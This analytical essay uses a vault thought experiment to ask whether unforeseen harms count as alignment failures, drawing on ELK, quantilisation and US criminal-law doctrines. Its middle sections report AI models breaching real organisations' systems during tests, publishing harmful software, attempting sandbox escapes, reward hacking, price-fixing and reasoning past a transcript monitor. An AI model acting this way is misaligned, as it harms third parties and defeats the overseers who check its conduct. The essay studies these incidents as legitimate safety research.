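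### Choosing at random from the best plans

The owner can't recognise an uncomputed harm, but they might limit how much selection can favour one. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a way to do this called quantilisation, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The worry behind it was that a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because nobody had included crashes in its objective. A quantiliser ranks a trusted pool of options by score and chooses at random from the best fraction q.

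Suppose the pool contains 1,000 plans and q is 0.1. A plan in the top 100 now has a 1 in 100 chance of being the choice, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the owner had picked from the whole pool. A plan outside the top 100 has no chance. So no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, and in general none becomes more than 1/q times as likely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition that also handles ties at the cut-off. Adding up the chances of all the harmful plans gives a limit on the risk:

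probability of harm ≤ base rate of harm / q

The limit holds even if every harmful plan is at the top of the ranking. The owner's rule leaves a base rate of 0.10%, so the risk is at most 1% at q = 0.1 and at most 10% at q = 0.01. In the bell-curve version of the example, the actual risks would be about 0.6% and 1.9%. For the shortlist of 1,039 plans, roughly the best thousandth of the pool, the limit is about 96% and gives the owner almost no protection, because all 1,000 harmful plans could be on the list.

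This works without anyone knowing which plans are harmful, so it is unusually well suited to harms that nobody has computed. It works better with an honest reporter. Without the owner's rule, the base rate would be 1.1%, and the limit at q = 0.1 would be 11% instead of 1%.

The most obvious drawback is that the owner gives up the highest-scoring plans. If scores follow a bell curve, a random plan from the best tenth scores about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and one from the best hundredth about 2.7. The best of 990,000 plans would score about 4.9. Some of that difference may be error in the score, but some is probably real. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation restricts all of a system's planning and is unlikely to be a cost-effective safety measure.

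Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more favourable to limits on capability in general. They study agents that pursue a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous full-strength optimisation is, since a large loss of performance may be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe but not to avoid an occasional failed plan.

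Quantilisation also needs a pool of plans that people have reason to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the pool to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random choice is very likely safe, and raises the question of where such a trusted distribution would come from. The vault's million plans are a doubtful source, because the planner may have already searched for high scores while producing them. If it did, uncomputed harms may be much more common than 0.10%, and the limit rises in proportion. Plans that people wrote for earlier nights would be easier to trust, but they would include few of the clever plans the owner wanted an AI system for.

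Finally, the limit applies to a single choice. If the risk were 1% a night and each night were independent, the owner would have about a 63% chance of carrying out at least one harmful plan in 100 nights. Picking at random from the whole pool would reduce that to about 10%, but the owner would lose the benefit of the ranking.

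## Whether an unforeseen harm is a failure of competence or of alignment

Some plans on the owner's shortlist end in a theft even though the reporter is honest and no part of the system is trying to lose the diamond. On one influential view, such a theft is a failure of competence, not of alignment. The label matters in practice because alignment researchers may reasonably leave failures of competence to whoever builds the next, more capable model.

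### Alignment as a question of motive

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this property.

He compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help H. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect because they don't know enough about the world, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. More knowledge would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because "aligned" describes only their motives.

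He treats mistakes about what H wants in the same way. If A thinks H likes apples and buys some, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. He calls this trying to do what H wants *de dicto*, meaning that A aims to do whatever H wants but can be wrong about what that is. The *de re* reading, which he does not intend, would require A to be trying to buy oranges, because that is what H actually wants.

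By this standard, a human guard who switched the bolts to the battery to save power, without thinking about when it would run out, would still be aligned with the owner. The standard is less clear when applied to the vault's AI system, because the predictor forecasts pixels, the planner keeps whatever scores well, and neither is obviously trying to do what the owner wants. Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" and says it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He rejects inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and most people are not trying to maximise that.

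ELK avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns a model's answers instead of its motives. But it separates competence from alignment in a similar way, since it also doesn't count a mistake as an alignment failure if the model has no latent knowledge that it is making one.

### Definitions that count what happens

Other researchers define alignment more broadly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", which requires an agent to understand those intentions and robustly achieve them. The owner intended to keep the diamond, so under this definition a plan that loses it to a theft at 22:10 is a failure of alignment, whatever the system was trying to do.

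The definition may cover too much. If an earthquake that nobody could have predicted opens the vault, the owner's intentions also go unachieved, but blaming the system's alignment would be strange. The word "robustly" presumably allows for this, but then somebody has to decide which failures a robust system would have avoided, which again raises the question of what it could have foreseen.

Suppose a system tries to let the thieves in but fails, so the diamond stays on its pedestal. A check of tonight's outcome would pass this system, while Christiano's definition, which is based on motive, correctly identifies it as dangerous. A definition based on motive has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a system that causes harm without intending to.

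Christiano accepts that a broader definition is defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broad one adds many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need completely different techniques. This is a reason to divide up research this way, but the owner can't use it to decide whether to approve a plan.

### The argument from competitiveness

The best argument for leaving unforeseen harms out of ELK is based on what people would use instead, a predictor without a reporter. Christiano and colleagues worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may work very well. Somebody would then have a strong incentive to build such a system and might deploy it despite the risk. A safe system has to compete with this unaligned benchmark.

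The benchmark misses the late theft too, because it uses the same predictor. Adding an honest reporter therefore makes the outcome of that plan no worse, and in the camera case it saves the diamond. If a rival's predictor can foresee the late theft, an honest reporter attached to that predictor would reveal it. So at any level of ability, the system with the reporter should be at least as safe as the system without it. Since more capable systems will presumably foresee more, the harms that both miss should become rarer.

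This is a good reason to think ELK is worth researching. But it only compares one AI system with another, and the owner has other options, such as keeping the bolts on the mains all night. The owner understands that plan, and it scores 90, compared with 92 for the battery plan. The battery plan uses slightly less electricity, but the owner loses the diamond.

The safeguard may also lead the owner to use the system more often. In the earlier example of a million plans, rejecting the reported harms cut the chance that a random plan was harmful from 1.1% to 0.10%. An owner without a reporter might distrust the planner and use it on only 10 nights a year, and should then expect 0.11 harmful plans a year. If having a reporter makes them confident enough to use it on 300 nights, they should expect 0.30, almost three times as many, even though each plan is eleven times safer.

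A defender can reply that the owner also gets 300 nights of protection, and that the mistake was to treat the limited guarantee as a complete one. The reply seems fair if somebody has told the owner what the guarantee leaves out.

### The victim's objection and the cheap check

The defender can accept the objection that the diamond is gone either way, because calling a theft a failure of competence doesn't make it less serious. The label is meant to indicate what kind of work would prevent the next theft.

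Christiano thinks that many of the problems he leaves out are less urgent. One possible reason is that developers already have a commercial incentive to fix them, since customers don't want to buy a system that overlooks things. That incentive applies only to harms that customers notice and can trace to the system. For example, the owner may never complain about a theft if the thieves leave a good fake on the pedestal.

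A harder objection is that the system could often have checked. Adding 20 minutes to 21:50 takes almost no effort, so "it didn't know" is a poor excuse. Christiano's partial answer is that an aligned system would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask about H's preferences, considering how important the decision is, how confident the system already is and how annoying the question would be. The same reasoning presumably applies to checking facts. An assistant who never checks anything is not trying very hard to help, and this reflects on their motives.

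But he also accepts that an aligned system may misjudge when to ask, so one missed check is weak evidence of misalignment. A pattern would be better evidence. If a system checks carefully whenever the answer could help it finish a task, but rarely when the answer might require it to stop, lack of ability is not a good explanation.

### Three breaches during testing

A real case has raised this question. On 30 July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

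The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to their prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could search.

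The three models had different evidence and reacted differently to it:

| Model | Evidence that the target was real | What the model concluded | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A working company website with the same name as the fictional target | The company was real; in two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Genuine security certificates and the correct date, among other signs | The internet was simulated | No |
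| An internal research model, in one run | A cloud account with no connection to the exercise | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Yes |

Before Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificates and took the date, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. It never revised that conclusion, and the software ran on 15 real systems.

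Anthropic classed the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model during a test. It saw no model pursue a goal of its own. The models had done what the exercise asked, mostly while mistaken about their surroundings. This closely matches Christiano's division between motive and knowledge. However, Anthropic added that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

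The classification never fitted Opus 4.7 particularly well, because that model knew the company was real. Any false belief it had was about permission.

### Why Anthropic changed its classification

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but added two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September (date from The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, 2026), in which it withdrew the July classification and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

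Much of the new evidence came from showing each result that Mythos 5 had received during its run to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context, and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results probably real. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real for only 1% of its actions, described the results as simulated for 72%, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

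Part of this gap may arise because the copies were asked directly whether the system was real or simulated, while the original model was working on something else, much as the vault's predictor only predicts pixels until the owner asks about a theft. The internal research model offers a fairer comparison because it spent a long part of its run investigating whether the internet was real. During that part, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy interpreted 66% of the same evidence that way. Being asked the question therefore can't explain the whole gap.

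The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after adding signs that the environment was real. In about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, the model acknowledged that the target might be real. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

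When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every rerun, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

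Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a model not making an easy check, though it had all the information it needed. In its reasoning, it considered who owned the system, or whether it had authorisation, in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked directly whether it was authorised, it answered "yes" 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it acknowledged every time that the permission did not.

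The reruns make the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more steps. It backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. But when the instructions let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time once its original target had gone down. This suggests some reluctance to attack systems that might be real, which the original instructions gave it little opportunity to act on.

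### What kind of failure it was

None of these runs is quite a late theft. Mythos 5 had worked out what the harm would be if the internet was real, but it was unclear whether it believed the internet was real. Whether a solution to ELK should have revealed the problem also depends on what it believed. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal state into words to examine 234 actions where the model's text called the environment simulated. For 44 of them, the translation indicated that the environment was real.

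If those translations are right, the model may have known at those points that the target was real, and an honest reporter should have said so. If they are wrong, the model had plenty of evidence but never drew that conclusion, so the limited guarantee would not apply. Anthropic treats the result as weak because the tools can produce false explanations.

Reading the model's own account would not have settled the matter either. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that a model which "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion" was exactly the possibility the company had been asked to rule out.

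A defender of Christiano's division can accept all of this. Anthropic reclassified the case after learning more about the models' motives, which is how the division is supposed to work. But that took about six weeks of reruns and required access to the models' internal states. Someone who has to approve a plan tonight will usually have to decide without knowing which kind of failure they are risking.

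### When training causes the ignorance

If training has rewarded a system for not working out a harm, the defender can answer that the system is still ignorant of it, whatever the reason. The system is not trying to harm anybody, and its developers should fix the training.

This is consistent with Christiano's definition, but it weakens the argument from competitiveness, according to which greater ability should fix the problem. If training rewards the system for missing certain harms, a more capable system may learn more precisely which ones to miss.

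There is fairly strong evidence that training can make a model reckless. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to take potentially harmful actions to do so. Anthropic later tested it in a simplified simulation of another July incident, in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's model carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so.

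There is less evidence that training caused the biased reading of evidence. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for the five models it examined, but the rate did not rise as training went on. In the most common form, which made up 42% of flagged episodes, the model argued that breaking a rule was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. This is closer to recklessness than ignorance, since the model had noticed the rule. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

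Anthropic had described similar behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. It said that Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. Fable 5 plainly had the relevant knowledge, so a greater ability to foresee harm would not obviously have helped.

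### Whether more capable systems miss less

The competitiveness argument also assumes that a system's ability to notice side effects will keep up with its other abilities. Critics can doubt this because training rewards success at the task and may reward noticing side effects only by accident. Defenders can answer that doing the task and noticing side effects both depend on predicting what an action will do, so progress in one should help the other, and that developers can train for both.

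Some relevant evidence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether models fail in consistent or inconsistent ways. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance.

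Suppose the owner asks a reporter 30 times whether the diamond will be stolen, and the right answer is "yes". We can score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and use squared error, one of several measures in the paper. If 12 answers are "yes", the average is 0.4, so the squared bias is 0.6², or 0.36, and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Variance makes up 40% of the total error of 0.60. If all 30 answers are "no", the total error is 1 and all of it is squared bias.

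Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

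Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the minimum of a function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

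They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This appears to support the competence view, but their measure doesn't separate competence from motive. They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, yet a reporter that answers "no" all 30 times because nothing in the system has worked out the theft would also have pure bias, without pursuing anything. Variance is easier to reduce than bias. Averaging 32 independent answers would cut the variance in the first example from 0.24 to 0.0075, but would do nothing for the reporter that always says "no".

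The study also used tasks whose scoring, its authors believe, matched what people wanted. They warn that where the training objective is badly specified, the resulting error could become the main kind of error as models improve. A score that ignores everything after 22:00 is such an objective. All four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's disclosure attacked the same wrong company, which looks like a consistent error, though four runs are too few to show much.

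More recent models allow a direct but rough test of whether more capable models are more cautious. Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. In a separate set of tasks, models could succeed only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
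|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The results don't clearly support either side. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than the older Opus models, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable model in its comparison, did much better than Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox, but it still took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 or 4.7.

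Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because the models that took severely harmful actions had always written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in these tests. The company suspects that the newer models improved because it removed training environments that rewarded cheating and added alignment training. If so, the defender is right that developers can train systems to be more careful, but these models did not become safer through extra capability alone.

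## What criminal law counts as knowing

Courts have long judged people who had the relevant facts but did not draw the conclusion. The case closest to the late theft is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, was serving a sentence for credit card fraud in federal prisons for men. In 1989, officials transferred her to a penitentiary in Terre Haute, Indiana, and placed her in its general population. By her account, another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks.

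Farmer sued the officials under the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. Both sides agreed that officials violate the ban if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's safety, but they disagreed about what deliberate indifference requires. Farmer argued that it is enough for an official to know facts that make the risk obvious. The officials argued that an official must know about the risk itself.

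The justices agreed with the officials that, to be liable, an official must be aware of facts from which somebody could infer a substantial risk of serious harm, and "he must also draw the inference". They reasoned that the Amendment bans punishments, and that failing to notice a danger is not punishment. Although the suit was civil, they took their test from the criminal law of recklessness. The trial court had ruled against Farmer because she had never told the officials she was worried, but the justices sent the case back because other evidence might show that the officials knew of the danger.

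A prison official in the predictor's position would not be liable for the late theft, because the predictor has the facts about the bolts, the battery and the thieves but never draws the inference. The limited guarantee also leaves out consequences the predictor never inferred.

The justices added that a jury may treat the obviousness of a risk as evidence that the official knew about it, because people usually notice obvious things. But the jury doesn't have to, and the official can still try to show that he missed the risk, or that he knew the facts and wrongly believed they posed no real danger.

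An official also cannot escape liability by refusing to confirm something he strongly suspects. In one of the justices' examples, which requires combining two facts much like the late theft, an official knows that some diseases pass from person to person and that staff are giving flu shots to prisoners with a single needle. He would be liable if he strongly suspected that a subordinate was about to explain the danger and refused to listen. If he had known both facts but not suspected the danger, he would have a defence, though a jury might not believe him.

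### The four levels of the Model Penal Code

The justices' definition of recklessness matches that of the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute drafted for US states to adapt. It has four levels of culpability. For a harmful result, they are:

- **Purpose:** the person's conscious object is to cause the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
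- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and this is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Negligence:** the person is not aware of such a risk but should be, and failing to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care.

Suppose a human guard switches the bolts to the battery at 21:50. He acts purposely if he wants the thieves to get the diamond. He acts knowingly if he only wants to save power but is practically certain that they will get it. He is reckless if he realises that the battery may run out and switches anyway, and at most negligent if he never thinks about its charge. When a statute does not specify a level, the Code requires at least recklessness, so by default the guard who never thought about the charge has committed no offence.

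The Code also counts a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". If the predictor gives a 95% chance that the people in the room below are thieves, it would count as knowing that they are. But this rule covers only existing facts. The theft at 22:10 is a future result of the plan, and knowing a future result requires practical certainty.

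The distinction between knowledge and recklessness affects how the owner should phrase a question. If the predictor puts the chance of a theft at 40%, a reporter that gives only its best guess can honestly answer "no" to "Will the diamond be stolen tonight?" but will answer "yes" to "Is there a substantial risk that I will lose the diamond?" The second question is better, and it also covers fires and floods. Likewise, the officials in Farmer's case could not have excused themselves by saying they did not know which inmate would attack her.

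### Wilful blindness

Lawyers call it wilful blindness when somebody avoids learning what he already suspects. The Supreme Court's main decision on the doctrine is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that its fryer was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha sold its fryers to a US company, which undercut SEB.

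Pentalpha was liable for encouraging infringement only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. Eight of the nine justices held that wilful blindness was enough, and set two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The justices found enough evidence of both. They could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later. They also rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, partly because it did not require active steps to stay ignorant. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* describes this as the Court's first decision to let wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, potentially in all federal criminal cases that require knowledge.

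Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He pointed out that someone can believe something is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. Anthropic's Mythos 5 may have done something similar when it decided, against strong evidence, that the internet was simulated. If that belief was sincere, the Model Penal Code would not count the model as knowing, even if its reasoning was bad.

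Like an honest reporter, Pentalpha's lawyer accurately reported what he had found, but his letter was nearly worthless because Pentalpha had kept the most useful fact from him. In the late theft case, though, nobody has kept anything from the reporter. The predictor meets neither requirement, because no part of it believes that a theft is probable or has taken steps to avoid finding out.

A system rewarded in training for not inferring thefts isn't wilfully blind either, but its developers might be. If they believe this training very probably removes such inferences, and they deliberately avoid testing for it, they meet both requirements. An owner might therefore learn more by asking the developers.

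In Farmer's case, the justices doubted that their test would encourage officials to stay ignorant of obvious risks. This is plausible for people, because a person usually has to suspect a risk to know what to avoid learning, and that suspicion counts against him. Training can produce ignorance in a predictor without any suspicion, so the predictor's owner can't rely on the same reasoning.

### Adding up what employees know

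In a large company, the facts that make up a conclusion may be spread over several people. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Judge Bownes (1987) considered cash withdrawals by a customer, James McDonough. US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, McDonough gave one teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single cash sum of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

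The bank was guilty only if it had wilfully failed to report, which required knowing the reporting rule. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work, so if employee A knew one part of the rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would punish it for poor internal communication, and argued that a company does not know something just because two departments have different halves of the information.

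Bownes upheld the instruction. He reasoned that companies divide knowledge into small components and should not escape responsibility by doing so. He quoted an earlier decision, under which a company cannot plead innocence by claiming that no single employee had all the information and "would have comprehended its full import".

This collective knowledge doctrine is the closest legal parallel to a network that represents the battery in one part and the thieves in another. On the reasoning that Bownes quoted, the company counts as knowing the conclusion that a person with all the facts would have reached. The doctrine therefore does more than add facts together, because somebody would still have to infer the theft from the facts about the bolts, the battery and the thieves.

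It is a little odd that a company whose employees each have one fact may count as knowing what follows from those facts together, when under the ruling in Farmer's case a prison official who has every fact himself but misses the inference is not liable. The two cases involved different laws, so they don't formally contradict each other. In Farmer's case, the U.S. Supreme Court also remarked that it would be conceptually difficult to look for the state of mind of a government body, as distinct from that of an individual official.

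In practice, the doctrine supplied only the bank's knowledge of the rule. For wilfulness, the jury also had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. The prosecution may hardly have needed to combine what different employees knew. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once decided not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

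Later judges have limited it further. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, refused to apply it to the False Claims Act, a civil law against knowingly making false claims for government money. The contractor SAIC had worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the recycling of radioactive materials while doing business with companies involved in that recycling. SAIC's contracts required it to disclose such conflicts of interest, and it had certified that it had none. The trial judge told the jury to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information".

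The appeal judges held that this was an error and that it was not harmless. Under that instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC knew its claims were false even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting business, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges quoted another court's warning against "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". They also cited two earlier decisions in which their own court had rejected or doubted the idea that a company's intention can be built from what separate employees did or knew.

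The judges did not think this would let companies use their internal structure to escape liability. The Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and evidence that a company's structure stopped it from learning the facts may prove either. But without deliberate ignorance or recklessness, failing to connect two facts is an innocent mistake.

### The tests as approval rules

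The owner could turn each of these tests into an approval rule by asking the reporter a question and rejecting the plan if the answer is "yes". Suppose the reporter is honest and makes no new inference unless the question requires one.

| Test | Question for the reporter | What happens to the late theft plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Did the system choose any part of this plan in order to lose the diamond? | Approved |
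| Knowledge | Has any part of the system concluded that a loss is practically certain? | Approved |
| High probability of a fact | Does the system think it highly probable that thieves are in the building? | Rejected, but so is every other plan for tonight |
| Recklessness | Has any part of the system identified a substantial risk of losing the diamond? | Approved |
| Obviousness as evidence | Do the facts in the system make a loss obvious? | Rejected, if the reporter puts the right facts together |
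| Wilful blindness | Did any part of the system think a loss highly probable and avoid checking? | Approved |
| Collective knowledge | Would a person who had all the facts in the system conclude that I will lose the diamond? | **Rejected** |
| The D.C. Circuit's limit | Did anyone arrange the system to keep such facts apart, or recklessly ignore that it might? | Approved, unless the developers did |

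The recklessness question works well in the camera case but doesn't help with the late theft. The question about thieves in the building gets a truthful "yes", but the thieves are there whichever plan the owner chooses, so the answer doesn't favour keeping the bolts on the mains.

Only the obviousness and collective knowledge questions can single out the battery plan, and both require the reporter to make the missing inference. Prosecutors have a much easier task because they start with an unreported withdrawal or an injured prisoner, then look back for the facts that pointed to it. The owner doesn't know what harm to start from, and there are far too many combinations of facts to check them all. Meeting the collective knowledge standard would therefore protect the diamond, but the rule doesn't provide a way to meet it.

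A solution to ELK would also make obviousness weaker evidence of knowledge. Juries infer that a defendant knew of a risk from how obvious it was, because they can't look inside the defendant's mind. An official who really missed an obvious risk will often struggle to convince them. If a reporter could reliably show the owner which inferences the predictor had made, it would be easy to prove that the predictor hadn't noticed the theft. Under the subjective test from Farmer's case, this better evidence would excuse more of these failures.

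### Applying mental states to AI systems

All of this assumes that the predictor can know, suspect or intend, and legal scholars disagree about whether AI systems can. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes an approach by the scholar Hallevy, who divides offences into those that require knowledge, those that require only negligence and those that require no mental element. A program that does not "know" that a criminal scheme is under way probably could not be guilty of an offence that requires knowledge, but it might be guilty of the other kinds.

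*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) recommends scepticism about attributing beliefs to machines, but accepts that an AI system can be aware of consequences if awareness only means having certain informational states. This definition is easier to apply to a network than one that requires consciousness, but it doesn't settle whether the predictor in the late theft case is aware of the theft. The predictor has informational states about the battery and the thieves. If those count as awareness of the theft, the definition removes the distinction between having facts and drawing an inference from them, which was central to Farmer's case. If they don't, somebody still has to establish which inferences the network has made.

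*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses other scholars' proposals for giving AI systems a guilty mind and includes a stricter definition, under which a system knows a fact if the fact is practically certain to it. The paper notes that the idea of deducing facts from a system's knowledge comes from symbolic AI, in which programs reason by formal logic. A court could at least ask which statements such a program's rules allow it to derive, but a trained network has no written list of statements or rules to start from.

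*Operational Agency* (2026) uses a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for a guilty mind instead of looking for beliefs, partly by analogy with corporate knowledge. It suggests that a broad goal, such as maximising user engagement at all costs, might indicate recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably leads to harmful content. The vault's planner has such a goal, because it seeks footage that looks good until 22:00 whatever happens afterwards. But a judgement that late thefts were foreseeable would be mostly about the people who chose the goal, and would not establish that the predictor knew about this theft.

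By contrast, *Unsettled Law* (2024) argues that generative models have no intent, because they only produce probable sequences of text. If so, it says, developers and owners may be effectively immune from criminal liability, however harmful the model's act. But it concedes that a model starts to look as if it has intent when it assesses a task, predicts outcomes, picks one and works towards it. The vault's system roughly fits that description, though it divides these steps between the planner and the predictor.

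If a person hands a decision to an AI system, it is also unclear whose mental state a court should examine. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises this problem but doesn't treat it as settled. For the late theft, examining the people seems more promising, because a court can ask whether the network's owner knew that the forecast ended at 22:00 without deciding whether a network can be reckless.

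### Blame afterwards and approval beforehand

The analogy has a more basic weakness. Criminal courts decide whether to punish somebody for an act that has already happened, and they protect people who were unaware of a risk because punishing them may be unjust. The owner is deciding whether to carry out a plan, and rejecting it punishes nobody. The owner would lose a little electricity by wrongly rejecting the battery plan, but would lose the diamond by wrongly approving it.

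Even in Farmer's case, the justices treated past and future harm differently. Farmer wanted compensation and an order keeping her out of penitentiaries. The justices said that a prisoner can ask for such an order before being attacked. Officials' awareness still matters, but the court looks at their attitudes when the prisoner sues and while the case continues. Once the evidence in court establishes an intolerable risk, the officials "could not plausibly persist in claiming lack of awareness", so the prisoner can in effect supply the inference that they failed to draw.

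A person or another program could do the same for the vault by working out the theft and presenting it to the system before approval. The system could then no longer honestly answer "no". This would be better than waiting for 22:10, but it helps only with harms that someone or something has worked out.

Justice Blackmun joined the decision in Farmer's case but would have gone further. He thought inhumane prison conditions violate the Constitution even if no official is to blame, because the prisoner's experience is the same either way. This view of punishment is open to dispute, since it finds a violation where nobody did anything culpable. It is much easier to accept when applied to approving plans, because the owner can refuse a plan that will lose the diamond without making any finding about the predictor's state of mind.

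The criminal tests offer a way to limit an approval rule. An owner who rejected every plan that might cause some harm would probably approve nothing. Recklessness requires a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, which means weighing the danger against the purpose of the act. The owner can keep that requirement and drop the requirement that somebody was conscious of the risk.

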